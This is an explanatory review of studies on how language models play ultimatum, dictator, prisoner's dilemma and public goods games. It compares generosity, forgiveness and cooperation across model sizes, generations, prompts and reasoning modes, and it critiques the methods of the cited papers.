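In the first studies, model size seemed to have a clear effect. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) had OpenAI models of several sizes predict whether various named people would accept an ultimatum offer. The larger models predicted that fair offers would be accepted and low ones rejected, much as people do, while the smaller models' predictions hardly changed with the amount offered. Chan and colleagues likewise found that larger instruct models were more likely to reject low offers.

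Small models of that period may not have understood the task. *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism* (2023) tested GPT-3 models in a dictator game and in a separate task where only their own payoff was at stake. The models that were worse at earning money for themselves were also less likely to share it, and their answers in the dictator game more often contained no discernible decision. The largest model, text-davinci-003, did share, but it gave substantially more of its money to other AI models than to people or a charity.

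### Do newer models bargain more strategically?

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, gave ten models both games in almost the same words. They copied the design of a 2011 field experiment by Andersen and colleagues in villages in northeast India, where wages were low enough for researchers to offer very large stakes. The stakes in that experiment ran from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or about 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. Polachek and colleagues added a stake of 200,000 rupees and collected about 300 answers from each model for each game at each stake.

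The instructions explicitly encouraged selfishness. They included a statement that the lowest offer would earn the proposer the most money, though in the ultimatum game this held only if the responder also wanted to earn as much as possible. Andersen and colleagues had chosen this wording to draw low offers from people. The prompts also began with an instruction to respond as if human, and the other player was fictional.

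The table gives simple averages over the four stakes that people also played. The paper calls two of the models GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, but the identifiers it lists are for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the table uses those names.

| Model | Ultimatum offer | Dictator gift | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29% | 15% | +14 |
| GPT-4 | 23% | 49% | −26 |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 46% | −12 |
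| GPT-5 | 45% | 31% | +14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 8% | −6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 24% | +14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 39% | −2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20% | 4% | +16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 0% | +4 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | 37% | −31 |

Only five of the ten models offered more in the ultimatum game than they gave as dictators. Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five fail to distinguish a game with possible retaliation from one without it. However, this split did not hold at every stake. At 200,000 rupees, GPT-3.5 Turbo offered less in the ultimatum game than it gave as a dictator, and at 2,000 rupees, Sonnet offered 40% in the ultimatum game and gave 20% as a dictator.

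The prompts may also have contributed to the negative gaps. Both include the advice to offer as little as possible, but the ultimatum prompt gives a longer argument for it, based on why a responder should accept any positive amount. A model that followed this argument would offer very little, which would not by itself show poor strategy. Giving away 37% or 49% in the dictator game would be the mistake if the goal were to earn money, because the advice there doesn't depend on any assumption about the other player.

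Release order explains part of the pattern. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have positive gaps, and the models they replaced have negative ones. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the average ultimatum offer rose by 11 points while the dictator gift fell by 15. Google's model became more generous in both games, but the increase was larger in the ultimatum game. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an exception, because it is the oldest of the ten models but has the same gap as GPT-5.

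Size is harder to judge because the developers don't publish it for most of these models. Opus is from the same generation as Sonnet but a higher price tier. It played more strategically, but in the dictator role it gave away a tenth as much as Sonnet. Reasoning ability doesn't predict the amounts either. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 all write out reasoning before they answer, but they offered 4%, 38% and 45%, respectively.

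Even these rankings depend on small details of the prompt. In another version of the ultimatum game, just before the model answered, the researchers repeated the instruction to respond as if human. This raised Kimi's offers by about 30 points, Opus's by 21 and GPT-4's by 15, and lowered Sonnet's by 7. *Can Machines Think Like Humans* (Ma, 2026), a study of several model families in dictator games, likewise found that how closely models resemble people varies with the model and the prompt in no clear pattern.

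### Giving away more than half

Self-interest and inequity aversion both predict offers of at most half. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) found that some models offered far more than half. They asked six models to divide amounts from $10 to $10,000 in an ultimatum game, and varied whether the model played for itself or advised a person and whether the responder was a person or another model. They told each model the rules but gave it no goal, and asked it how much to propose and why.

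Araujo and Uhlig sort the answers into three classes. A payoff-maximizing proposer offers almost nothing, a human-like one offers close to half, and an altruistic one offers considerably more than half. They also asked each model to name the lowest share it would accept as a responder. The averages below cover all stakes and combinations of players.

| Model | Parameters | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share |
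|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 68% | 36% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 62% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 32 billion | 33% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 44% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini | not published | 8% | 0.2% |

GPT-5 mini came closest to maximizing its payoff, and the two smallest models were the most altruistic. However, the same model's answers could fall into different classes. The large Llama's average offer of 44% looks human-like, but its offers varied widely. The paper estimates that it offered about 92% when playing for itself against another model for $10, but only about 20% when it advised a person instead. Gemma and the distilled DeepSeek model also moved between classes when the players or the stakes changed.

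The two smallest models also set the highest minimum offers as responders, whereas in the early OpenAI studies it was the larger models that rejected low offers. Six models from five developers can't establish a general effect of size, but they do show that the early trend doesn't always hold. The minimums were also answers to a hypothetical question, and a model might respond differently to an actual offer.

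Araujo and Uhlig suggest that a model might give away 90% of the money because RLHF may have overcorrected some models toward politeness. In their written explanations, the models mostly give a different reason. They recommend a large offer because it is more likely to be accepted, and rejection leaves the proposer with nothing. In one case, Mistral advised a person to keep $1 and give another AI model $9 to maximize the chance of a nonzero outcome. In the abstract of a revised version of their paper, Araujo and Uhlig state that the altruistic offers "actually reflect acceptance risk".

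If that is right, the supposed altruism is excessive caution about rejection. Mistral would rarely need to offer 90%, since a responder who dislikes inequality accepts 50%. But a model's written explanation doesn't reliably show what produced its answer, as Araujo and Uhlig caution. A dictator game, which their study doesn't include, would be a better test, because a model that gives only to avoid rejection should stop giving when rejection is impossible.

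### How much do generous proposers give up?

Araujo and Uhlig compare each proposer's payoff with the most it could have kept while still making an acceptable offer. They assume that a human responder accepts 25% or more, the same threshold as for the responder with an envy weight of 0.5, so a proposer can keep at most 75%. A proposer that offers half gives up a third of what it could have kept, and one that offers 10% gives up all of it because the responder rejects the offer. For model responders, the threshold is the average minimum that the same model gave when it was the responder.

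| Model playing for itself | Payoff given up against a model | Payoff given up against a person |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47% | 77% |
| Mistral 7B | 11% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 28% | no figure |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 97% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 60% |

The paper treats these losses as further possible evidence that alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make models helpful and safe, costs them money. That is plausible for the two Llama models, which gave away most of the pot, but it doesn't fit GPT-5 mini or Gemma. In the paper's regressions, each offered human responders less than 25% on average, which means many of their losses must come from offers that the assumed responder would reject. A proposer can lose 60% by offering too much or too little, and this measure doesn't distinguish between the two.

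The measure also gives odd results when the threshold is very low. GPT-5 mini gave up 96% of the attainable payoff when it advised a person playing against another model, even though its offers in that setting averaged around 1%. Offers that small can lead to so large a loss only if they are rejected, so some of them evidently fell just below the model's own threshold and the calculation counted them as total failures.

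### Are the models more generous than people?

People in the Indian experiment offered 19% on average in the ultimatum game. Of the ten models that Polachek and colleagues tested, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 offered more than people at every stake, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro always offered less. The other four offered more than people at some stakes and less at others.

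But 19% is an unusually low benchmark, because the instructions discouraged generosity. Only GPT-5 exceeds the 40% average that Oosterbeek and colleagues found across many experiments. The comparison with the Indian villagers is still useful, since they read similar instructions. It shows that the more generous models were either less influenced by the advice than people were, or influenced by the instruction to act human, which the villagers didn't receive.

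In *Comparative analysis of large language models and human behavior in the Dictator Game*, published in the *Journal of the New Economic Association*, Shenkman, Parshakov and Matkin (2026), economists at the Higher School of Economics in Perm, tested ten American, Chinese and Russian models. Russian media reported in July 2026 that the models gave 41% to 68% more than people. According to the news site Rambler, people in earlier experiments gave 28% to 30% of the money, so the models would have given roughly 40% to 50%, close to an even split.

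In another version, where the dictator could take money from the other player, the models did so 29% less often than people and took less when they did. Rambler lists Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Llama as closest to human behavior and "GPT-4-mini" and Qwen as the most generous. The list doesn't give exact versions and sizes for most of the models, so it can't show whether larger or newer ones gave more.

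A companion study by the same group, *Гендерные различия в игре диктатора* ("Gender differences in the dictator game"; Parshakov, Paklina and colleagues, 2026), ranks the developers differently. It had five models divide $10 while playing people described in twenty profiles. Grok-4 and YandexGPT 5 Pro were the most generous, and Qwen3-235B and GigaChat 2 Max were the least. In the group's other study, Qwen was among the most generous models and Grok was relatively human-like. The two studies may have used different model versions and prompts, but the developer's name is not enough to predict how much a model will give.

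The human benchmark varied even more. In the companion study, models gave an average of $3.57 when playing men and $4.18 when playing women. In the 1998 experiment it adapted, men gave $0.82 and women $1.60. The models look about two and a half to four times as generous as people in this comparison, but at most 1.7 times as generous in the other. The models' gifts were similar or slightly lower in the companion study than in the other study, so the larger ratio comes from how little people gave in the 1998 experiment.

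### Is an even split fairness or a default answer?

A model that gives half may be weighing the other player's interests, or it may produce "half" in response to any prompt about dividing something. People also use the even split as a rule of thumb, and half is their most common offer in the ultimatum game. One way to distinguish the two explanations is to vary details that should matter to a fair player and details that shouldn't, then check whether only the first kind changes the model's answer.

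In a study by Polachek and colleagues, GPT-4 gave 48% to 50% in the dictator game at every stake, despite being advised to give as little as possible, but offered only 17% to 32% in the ultimatum game. A player who feels guilty enough to give half as a dictator should offer at least half when the other player can also reject the offer. GPT-4's even split therefore doesn't reflect a stable dislike of inequality, or at least not one that persists when the instructions change.

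Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more rigid. As a dictator, it gave exactly half in all 300 answers at each of three stakes (20, 200 and 200,000 rupees). At 2,000 rupees, it gave exactly 20% every time. At 20,000 rupees, it gave 35% on average, with the spread that 150 answers of 20% and 150 of 50% would produce. Half of the prompts at each stake included the detail that the model already had 493 rupees, which may have switched it from one fixed answer to the other. In the ultimatum game with the repeated instruction to respond as if human, Sonnet offered 30% in all 1,500 answers, whatever the stake or its wealth.

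Such uniformity means that 300 answers contain hardly more information than one. It doesn't rule out fairness, since a firmly fair player would also answer the same way every time. The changes with the stake are more informative. People's ultimatum offers in the Indian experiment fell steadily, from 24% of the smallest stake to 12% of the largest, as one would expect if fairness costs more when more money is involved. Sonnet's dictator gifts dropped from 50% to 20% and then returned to 50% as the stake grew. GPT-5's went from 46% at 20 rupees to 13% at 2,000 and back up to 47% at 200,000. Neither a fixed sense of fairness nor a growing temptation to keep the money explains a dip at middle stakes.

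The models' explanations can't settle the question, although they often mention fairness. Rambler reports that models in the Higher School of Economics study gave more when they used words such as "trust", "fairness" and "equality", and less when they used "rationality". In the ultimatum game, however, Araujo and Uhlig found that models mostly invoked fairness as a way to get an offer accepted. The models often still talked about fairness after a change of stake or opponent had moved them away from an even split.

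## Are more capable models more forgiving in repeated play?

More capable models are mostly less forgiving than weaker ones, although they return cooperation more reliably. In Affonso, the nine frontier models cooperated an average of 75% of the time after the other player had cooperated and 3.6% of the time after the other player had defected. The sixteen cheaper models averaged 47% and 9.5%.

### What the two probabilities can distinguish

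Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move, so its reciprocation is 100% and its forgiveness is 0%. A player who always defects scores 0% on both. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for the rest of the game. Its forgiveness is also 0%, and its reciprocation is 100% before the first defection and 0% afterwards.

Forgiveness in this narrow sense therefore can't distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger, although only grim trigger responds to a single defection by defecting for the rest of the game. Suppose the other player defects in round 1 and cooperates in rounds 2 to 10. Tit-for-tat defects in round 2 and then cooperates, while grim trigger defects in all nine remaining rounds, which shows up as low reciprocation.

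A little forgiveness is useful because players sometimes defect by accident. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns punishing each other until one of them forgives a defection. Generous tit-for-tat forgives at random, and the version that Payne and Alloui-Cros entered in their tournaments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) forgives 10% of defections. But a high forgiveness rate isn't always a sign of generosity, since a player who chooses by tossing a coin forgives half of all defections.

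### GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3

The best-known early result comes from *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. In each round, players earned 8 points each for mutual cooperation and 5 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector earned 10 and the cooperator got nothing. The basic prompt stated the rules but no goal. One opponent was a program that defected in round 1 and cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 cooperated with it in round 1, then defected in all nine later rounds.

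Grim trigger plays this way, but so would a player exploiting an opponent that never retaliates. GPT-4 earned 90 points by defecting nine times against such an opponent, while tit-for-tat would have earned 74. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and then always cooperate, it defected from the first round, which earns the maximum possible score of 95.

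But profit doesn't fully explain GPT-4's refusal to forgive. When the researchers mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 cooperated again from round 3, even though the payoff from defecting hadn't changed. It could evidently treat a defection as a mistake, but it didn't do so unprompted. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, reports that the refusal to forgive persisted when the researchers changed the option labels, the cover story, the length of the game and the stated goal.

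*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) reached a more favorable conclusion about two other models of that period, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. In each setting, the models played 100 games of 100 rounds against an opponent that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, and were told to get as many points as possible in the long run. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving when the opponent defected in fewer than 30% of rounds, and their play then looked most like unconditional cooperation. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time even when the opponent almost always cooperated, and approached 100% only when the opponent never defected.

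Both Llama models had 70 billion parameters, so size doesn't explain why the newer one was less forgiving. The newer model was arguably also the better player, since the models had been prompted to earn points. The opponent chose at random, so cooperating couldn't influence its later choices, and the more forgiving models gave up points they would have earned by defecting.

The claim that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were nicer than people also rests on an inexact comparison. Fontana and colleagues compared the models with published experiments in which people played other people, who, unlike the models' opponents, respond to a player's moves. Their "forgiving" score also differs from the probability used here, because it also penalizes a player who keeps defecting after the opponent has tried to make peace.

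Some of Llama 2's generosity may have come from trouble processing a long game history. Against an opponent that always defected, it switched to defection within about ten rounds. But when the prompt contained the full history, it drifted back toward cooperation, and after round 50 it cooperated fully. When the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. The main results therefore use the ten-round window.

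### Recent models

The table gives reciprocation and forgiveness for a selection of the 25 models in Affonso, whose example prompt sets no goal.

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% |
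| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% |
| Ministral 14B | 48.3% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Forgiveness fell across generations in several product lines. In OpenAI's Mini line, it fell from 18.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 5.6% with GPT-4.1 Mini and 2.8% with GPT-5 Mini. In Google's Flash line, it rose from 6.1% to 11.1% and then dropped to 0.3%. Over the same releases, reciprocation fell to 10.5% in the Mini line and rose to 83.6% in the Flash line. GPT-5 Mini forgives little because it hardly cooperates with anyone, while Gemini 3 Flash cooperates readily but stops when the other player does.

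The models with the highest forgiveness rates may not be the kindest. Ministral 14B and DeepSeek-R1 forgive more than a fifth of defections but return only about half of all cooperation, so their choices depend only weakly on the other player's moves. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more after a defection than after cooperation, which Affonso points out an opponent could exploit by defecting. However, the rates pool ten different games, so Llama's pattern could also arise if it cooperated most in the games where its opponents defected most.

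Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" and likens them to grim trigger, while placing Claude Opus near tit-for-tat. The two probabilities don't support that distinction, since both strategies have a forgiveness of zero. Gemini 3 Flash's high reciprocation is evidence against a permanent grudge. If it always defects in the last round, as the study reports for the whole Gemini 3 family, it can cooperate in at most eight of the nine rounds that follow another round, or 89%. Its reciprocation rate of 83.6% is close to that maximum. Opus 4.6 forgave about 8 of 179 defections and Gemini 3 Pro about 5 of 181, a difference too small to interpret.

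Some of the difference between tiers may be due to the opponents. The frontier models played only against fixed strategies, one of which always defects. Cooperating after a fifth defection in a row is closer to naivety than to forgiveness, but it counts the same in the pooled rate as cooperating after a first defection.

### How long does a feud last?

Even the difference between 4.5% and 0.3% matters little in a ten-round game. If two players are stuck in mutual defection and each forgives with a probability of 4.5%, both defect again with a probability of 0.955 × 0.955, or 0.912, so at least one cooperates with a probability of 0.088. The average wait for cooperation is therefore 1/0.088, or about 11 rounds, compared with about 167 rounds at 0.3%. With eight rounds left, the chance that either player cooperates at least once is 52% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower.

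When both players are defecting, one cooperative move usually doesn't restore cooperation. The player who receives it will probably cooperate in the next round, but the player who made it has just seen another defection and will probably defect. They then alternate, like the two tit-for-tat players after a slip. If each player responds only to the other's last move, and cooperates at Opus's rates of 92.8% after cooperation and 4.5% after defection, a pair needs about 50 rounds on average to get from mutual defection to a round in which both cooperate. The games in the study are much too short for forgiveness of 4% to 9% to prevent players from getting locked into mutual defection, as Affonso suggests it does.

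In Payne and Alloui-Cros's experiments, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, was the most likely to resume cooperating after the other player had exploited it, ahead of GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers told the models to maximize their total score in games that had a 10% chance of ending after each round. When these three models played in the same tournament, each cooperated in more than 92% of its decisions, so they had few defections to forgive.

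### The last round

After the final round, players have no chance to punish defection or reward cooperation. The prompts in Affonso include the number of rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds and Opus 4.5 in 56.3%. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1% of ninth rounds but in none of its 61 final rounds, and GPT-4.1's rate fell from 47.1% to 1.5% between the same rounds. People typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds.

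Gemini's pattern earns the most against tit-for-tat. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating for ten rounds earns 30 points, defecting only in the last round earns 32, and always defecting earns 14. Affonso therefore treats Gemini's cooperation as a strategy for building a reputation and then exploiting it, but proposes that cooperation is a "terminal value" for Claude, something the model pursues for its own sake.

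The evidence that Gemini plays strategically is convincing, because its play changes exactly when the incentive does. It is less clear why Claude cooperates. Opus 4.6 almost never cooperates after a defection, so it doesn't value cooperation unconditionally. Its cooperation rate also barely changes between round 9 (55.6%) and round 10, as would happen if it played tit-for-tat and ignored the end of the game. That could reflect a commitment to treating a cooperative partner fairly, or a failure to think about the last round.

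Claude may play the last round like the others because it has a lasting attachment to cooperation, or because it isn't inclined to reason backward from the end of the game, a possibility Affonso acknowledges. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 also played the last round like the others, and it is hard to credit GPT-4 with a lasting attachment to cooperation. Claude's written reasons give some support to the first explanation, since they mention fairness and mutual benefit even in round 10. Telling Claude to maximize its own points would help to separate the two explanations, but Affonso's study didn't run its planned variations in stated goals on a large scale.

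Claude's lead over people is also partly due to the opponents each faced. The human figure comes from games between people, many of whom have started defecting by the end, whereas Claude played against fixed rules, several of which keep cooperating as long as their partner does. The pattern also doesn't hold for all of Anthropic's frontier models, since Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 60.9% in round 9 to 32.2% in round 10.

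### Does a longer memory help?

A model can retaliate for an earlier defection only if that defection is still in its prompt. *The Memory Curse* varied how many past rounds the models could see. Seven open-weight models played copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds while seeing the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. The prompt included instructions to aim for long-term cumulative reward and to reason step by step, and it gave the probability of another round as 99%.

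Besides the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, the models played the traveler's dilemma and the trust game. In the traveler's dilemma, both players name an amount, and the one who names less gains at the other's expense. In the trust game, one player hands over money that grows in value and relies on the other to return some.

With no history, most models cooperated little, since they had no record of whether the others had cooperated. A short history usually raised cooperation sharply. In the trust game, for example, GPT-OSS 120B's cooperation rose from 3% with no history to 93% with two rounds of history. The table shows how cooperation changed as the visible history grew from 2 rounds to 80.

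| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97% → 85% | 75% → 50% | 25% → 17% | 38% → 35% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% → 100% | 74% → 53% | 70% → 35% | 51% → 10% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 92% → 21% | 44% → 5% | 42% → 3% | 29% → 3% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 100% → 100% | 99% → 98% | 89% → 8% | 98% → 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 51% → 7% |
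| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% → 100% | 75% → 4% | 93% → 13% | 93% → 7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100% → 100% | 83% → 46% | 99% → 100% | 45% → 2% |

The study classifies 10 of the 28 combinations of model and game as immune (cooperation stayed at 95% or more) and 18 as affected. The published rates meet that threshold in only nine combinations. The tenth is apparently Qwen in the trust game, where cooperation dipped to 90% with ten visible rounds before recovering. No model was immune in all four games, and Mistral 7B and GPT-OSS 20B were immune in none.

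Larger size only partly protected against a loss of cooperation. The two GPT-OSS models are the cleanest comparison because they belong to one family. In the prisoner's dilemma, the larger one always cooperated when it could see at least one previous round, while the smaller one's cooperation collapsed. In the other three games, the larger model's cooperation started higher but ended nearly as low. Qwen, with about a quarter as many parameters as GPT-OSS 120B, kept cooperating in two games where GPT-OSS 120B did not.

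The decline comes from what the history contains. When the researchers kept 80 rounds in the trust game prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation, cooperation largely recovered. A two-round window therefore enforces a kind of forgiveness, because a defection drops out of the prompt two rounds later. With an 80-round window, a single defection and the retaliation that follows stay in the prompt. When two copies of Llama 4 Scout played the trust game, one seeing 2 rounds and the other 80, the copy with the longer memory cooperated 28 percentage points less often.

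Models also differ in how they reason about the same record. Llama 3.3 and Qwen often mentioned past defections but still cooperated, citing the long-term benefits. Fine-tuning Mistral on reasoning of that kind removed most of its decline in cooperation. Switching off written reasoning often increased cooperation too. In the most extreme case, with 80 visible rounds, Llama 3.3 cooperated in 7% of trust game decisions when it reasoned and in 100% when it answered directly. One exception was Gemma in the public goods game. It contributed about half the time with reasoning, but without it earned only what a group that contributes nothing would earn.

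## Does training a model to reason make it less cooperative?

Written reasoning lowers cooperation in many models when defecting earns more in the current round, and eliminates it in some. But this is not a general effect of reasoning training. One Claude model barely changed when researchers switched its reasoning on, and reasoning models released since late 2025 cooperate readily with partners who reciprocate. The evidence fits a narrower explanation, that reasoning helps a model find the action with the highest payoff, and many models then take it.

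### Asking GPT-4o to think in steps

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, first gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a four-player public goods game. Each player could contribute all of its 100 points or none, and the experimenters doubled the pot. The prompt gave no goal and described everything else, including future interaction, as uncertain. The model made one choice per trial without seeing the other players' choices, and each condition had 100 trials.

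When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96% of trials. Li and Shirado then had it write a fixed number of reasoning steps before its answer. With five or six steps, cooperation fell by roughly 60%, and with fifteen it was 33%, so the extra steps made little difference. In another condition, they showed the model its first answer and told it to reflect on that answer, consider the outcomes and respond again. This reduced cooperation by 57.7%, to about 40%.

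Only the prompt changed in this experiment, so differences in training can't explain the result. One printed example suggests an explanation. GPT-4o's five steps were to clarify the objective, analyze cooperation, analyze defection, compare the outcomes, and account for uncertainty while "maximizing self-interest" ("ensure self-interest" in an earlier version of the paper). The researchers had asked only for a number of steps, so the model apparently introduced this goal itself. The goal favors defection in a single round, because a player gets back only 50 of the 100 points it contributes. A single example doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way.

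### Five pairs of models

Li and Shirado compared five models with their reasoning counterparts, again without stating a goal. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player could keep 100 points or give them to the other player, who received double. The possible payoffs were therefore 300, 200, 100 and 0, which create the same dilemma as 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table shows how play differed between the non-reasoning and reasoning versions of each model.

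| Pair | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation | Public goods: cooperation | Dictator game: share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off → on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning off → on | 100% → 0% | 64% → 0% | 50% → 10% |

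Cooperation fell in every case, but by widely varying amounts. DeepSeek-V3 defected in 97 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas without a reasoning mode, so a model doesn't need one to defect. Tewolde and colleagues also found that recent non-reasoning models defect in one-shot dilemmas, though their prompts told the models to be selfish.

The OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek pairs each consist of two separate products. Li and Shirado assume that the models in a pair share training data and design because their developers released them close together. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1 that December. But the developers may also have changed other parts of post-training in between. The Claude and Qwen comparisons better isolate the effect of reasoning, because the researchers switched it on and off within the same model. With reasoning on, Qwen went from always cooperating in the prisoner's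 dilemma to never cooperating, while Claude, which could use up to 6,144 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, still cooperated in 96 of 100 trials.

The order of the options may have exaggerated the differences between reasoning and non-reasoning models. Option A was always the cooperative choice, and Li and Shirado acknowledge that future work should randomize the order. A model that answers directly may favor whichever option comes first, as Bin Tareaf's reversal test suggests for Qwen3 14B. The dictator game avoids this problem because the model names an amount. The reasoning model still gave less in all five pairs, but in four of them the drop was 8 to 21 percentage points, far smaller than the largest drops in the other games. People give a little over a quarter on average. The non-reasoning versions of Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude gave more than that, and their reasoning versions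 were closer to the human average.

### Less punishment, but not everywhere

A player can also support cooperation by paying to punish those who don't cooperate. Li and Shirado tested this in three games:

- In the ultimatum game, the model stated the lowest offer it would accept.
- In second-party punishment, the model had given 50 points to a partner who gave nothing back. It could pay 6 points to take 30 from that partner.
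- In third-party punishment, the model could pay the same price to punish a player who had taken points from someone else.

Second-party punishment fell in all five pairs, for example from 92% to 74% in Claude and from 96% to 57% in Qwen. Third-party punishment fell from 98% in GPT-4o to 59% in o1, and also fell in the Google and Qwen pairs, but rose slightly to 100% in the DeepSeek and Claude pairs. The lowest acceptable ultimatum offer rose from 10% of the money in DeepSeek-V3 to 22% in R1.

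That last result is hard to explain if reasoning simply makes models selfish, because a selfish responder would accept any positive offer. Yet R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game.

### What a group of reasoning models earns

In a third experiment, groups of four models played the public goods game for ten rounds. The groups covered every mix of GPT-4o and o1, from four copies of one to four copies of the other. The models were told the results of earlier rounds but not how many rounds remained. Groups with only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups with only o1 earned 740.

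These totals appear to exclude the points players received at the start of each round. Each contribution of 100 points adds 100 to the group's wealth, so four players who always cooperate gain 4,000 over ten rounds. A total of 3,932 therefore corresponds to a cooperation rate of about 98%, and 740 to about 19%. Because the earnings gap is just the cooperation gap measured in points, it isn't separate evidence of harm.

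In mixed groups, copies of o1 earned more than their GPT-4o partners, at least in the early rounds, by benefiting from contributions they didn't match. GPT-4o then contributed less over time, which reduced the advantage of defecting. Meanwhile, o1 contributed a little more, so it was adjusting to its partners rather than following a fixed rule of always defecting. In groups with two of each model, cooperation started at about 57.5% and settled below 50%.

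### Fast and slow decisions in people

Li and Shirado's paper takes its title from a 2012 study by Rand, Greene and Nowak, who found that people who decided quickly in a public goods game were more likely to contribute. They concluded that people cooperate by intuition and that reflection can suppress the impulse. Li and Shirado argue that language models behave similarly.

The human finding is disputed, and Li and Shirado describe the later results as mixed. They cite Capraro and Cococcioni (2016), who report the opposite effect, with extreme time pressure favoring self-regarding choices. *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (2026) cites an experiment by Andersen, Gneezy and colleagues in which time to reflect did not change behavior in dictator games.

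Even a firm result in humans would only loosely predict how models behave. A person in a hurry still has motives and some understanding of the game, while a model that answers without reasoning first gives whichever answer its training made most likely. That answer may result from training to sound helpful.

Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback produced the giving. They trace the greed to reasoning techniques that researchers first developed to win zero-sum games such as poker, in which one player's gain is another's loss. This history is speculative. GPT-4o cooperated less when a prompt asked it to reason in several steps, so reasoning training isn't necessary for the effect.

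### A longer game with rewards and punishments

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven copies of the same model play 15 rounds of a public goods game, without stating a goal. In each round, every player received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups and decided how much to contribute to that group's pot. The pot grew by a factor of 1.6, and the group's members shared it equally. Players in one group could then spend up to 20 additional tokens on sanctions. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token as a reward or took away 3 as a punishment. The other group had no sanctions, and its members kept the additional tokens.

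If all seven players join the same group, each player gets back 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of every token they contribute. Each player earns 52 tokens per round if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes, and 40 if nobody contributes.

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Decisions to contribute 5 or less | Chose the group with sanctions | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 46.8 |
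| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 39.8 |

Each of the four non-reasoning models contributed more than any of the reasoning models. The widest gap was between Llama and o1-mini, which come from different developers. Comparing two small OpenAI models is fairer, and the difference is still large. GPT-4o mini contributed 14.9 tokens and o1-mini contributed 5.4, though the two models may also differ in ways other than reasoning.

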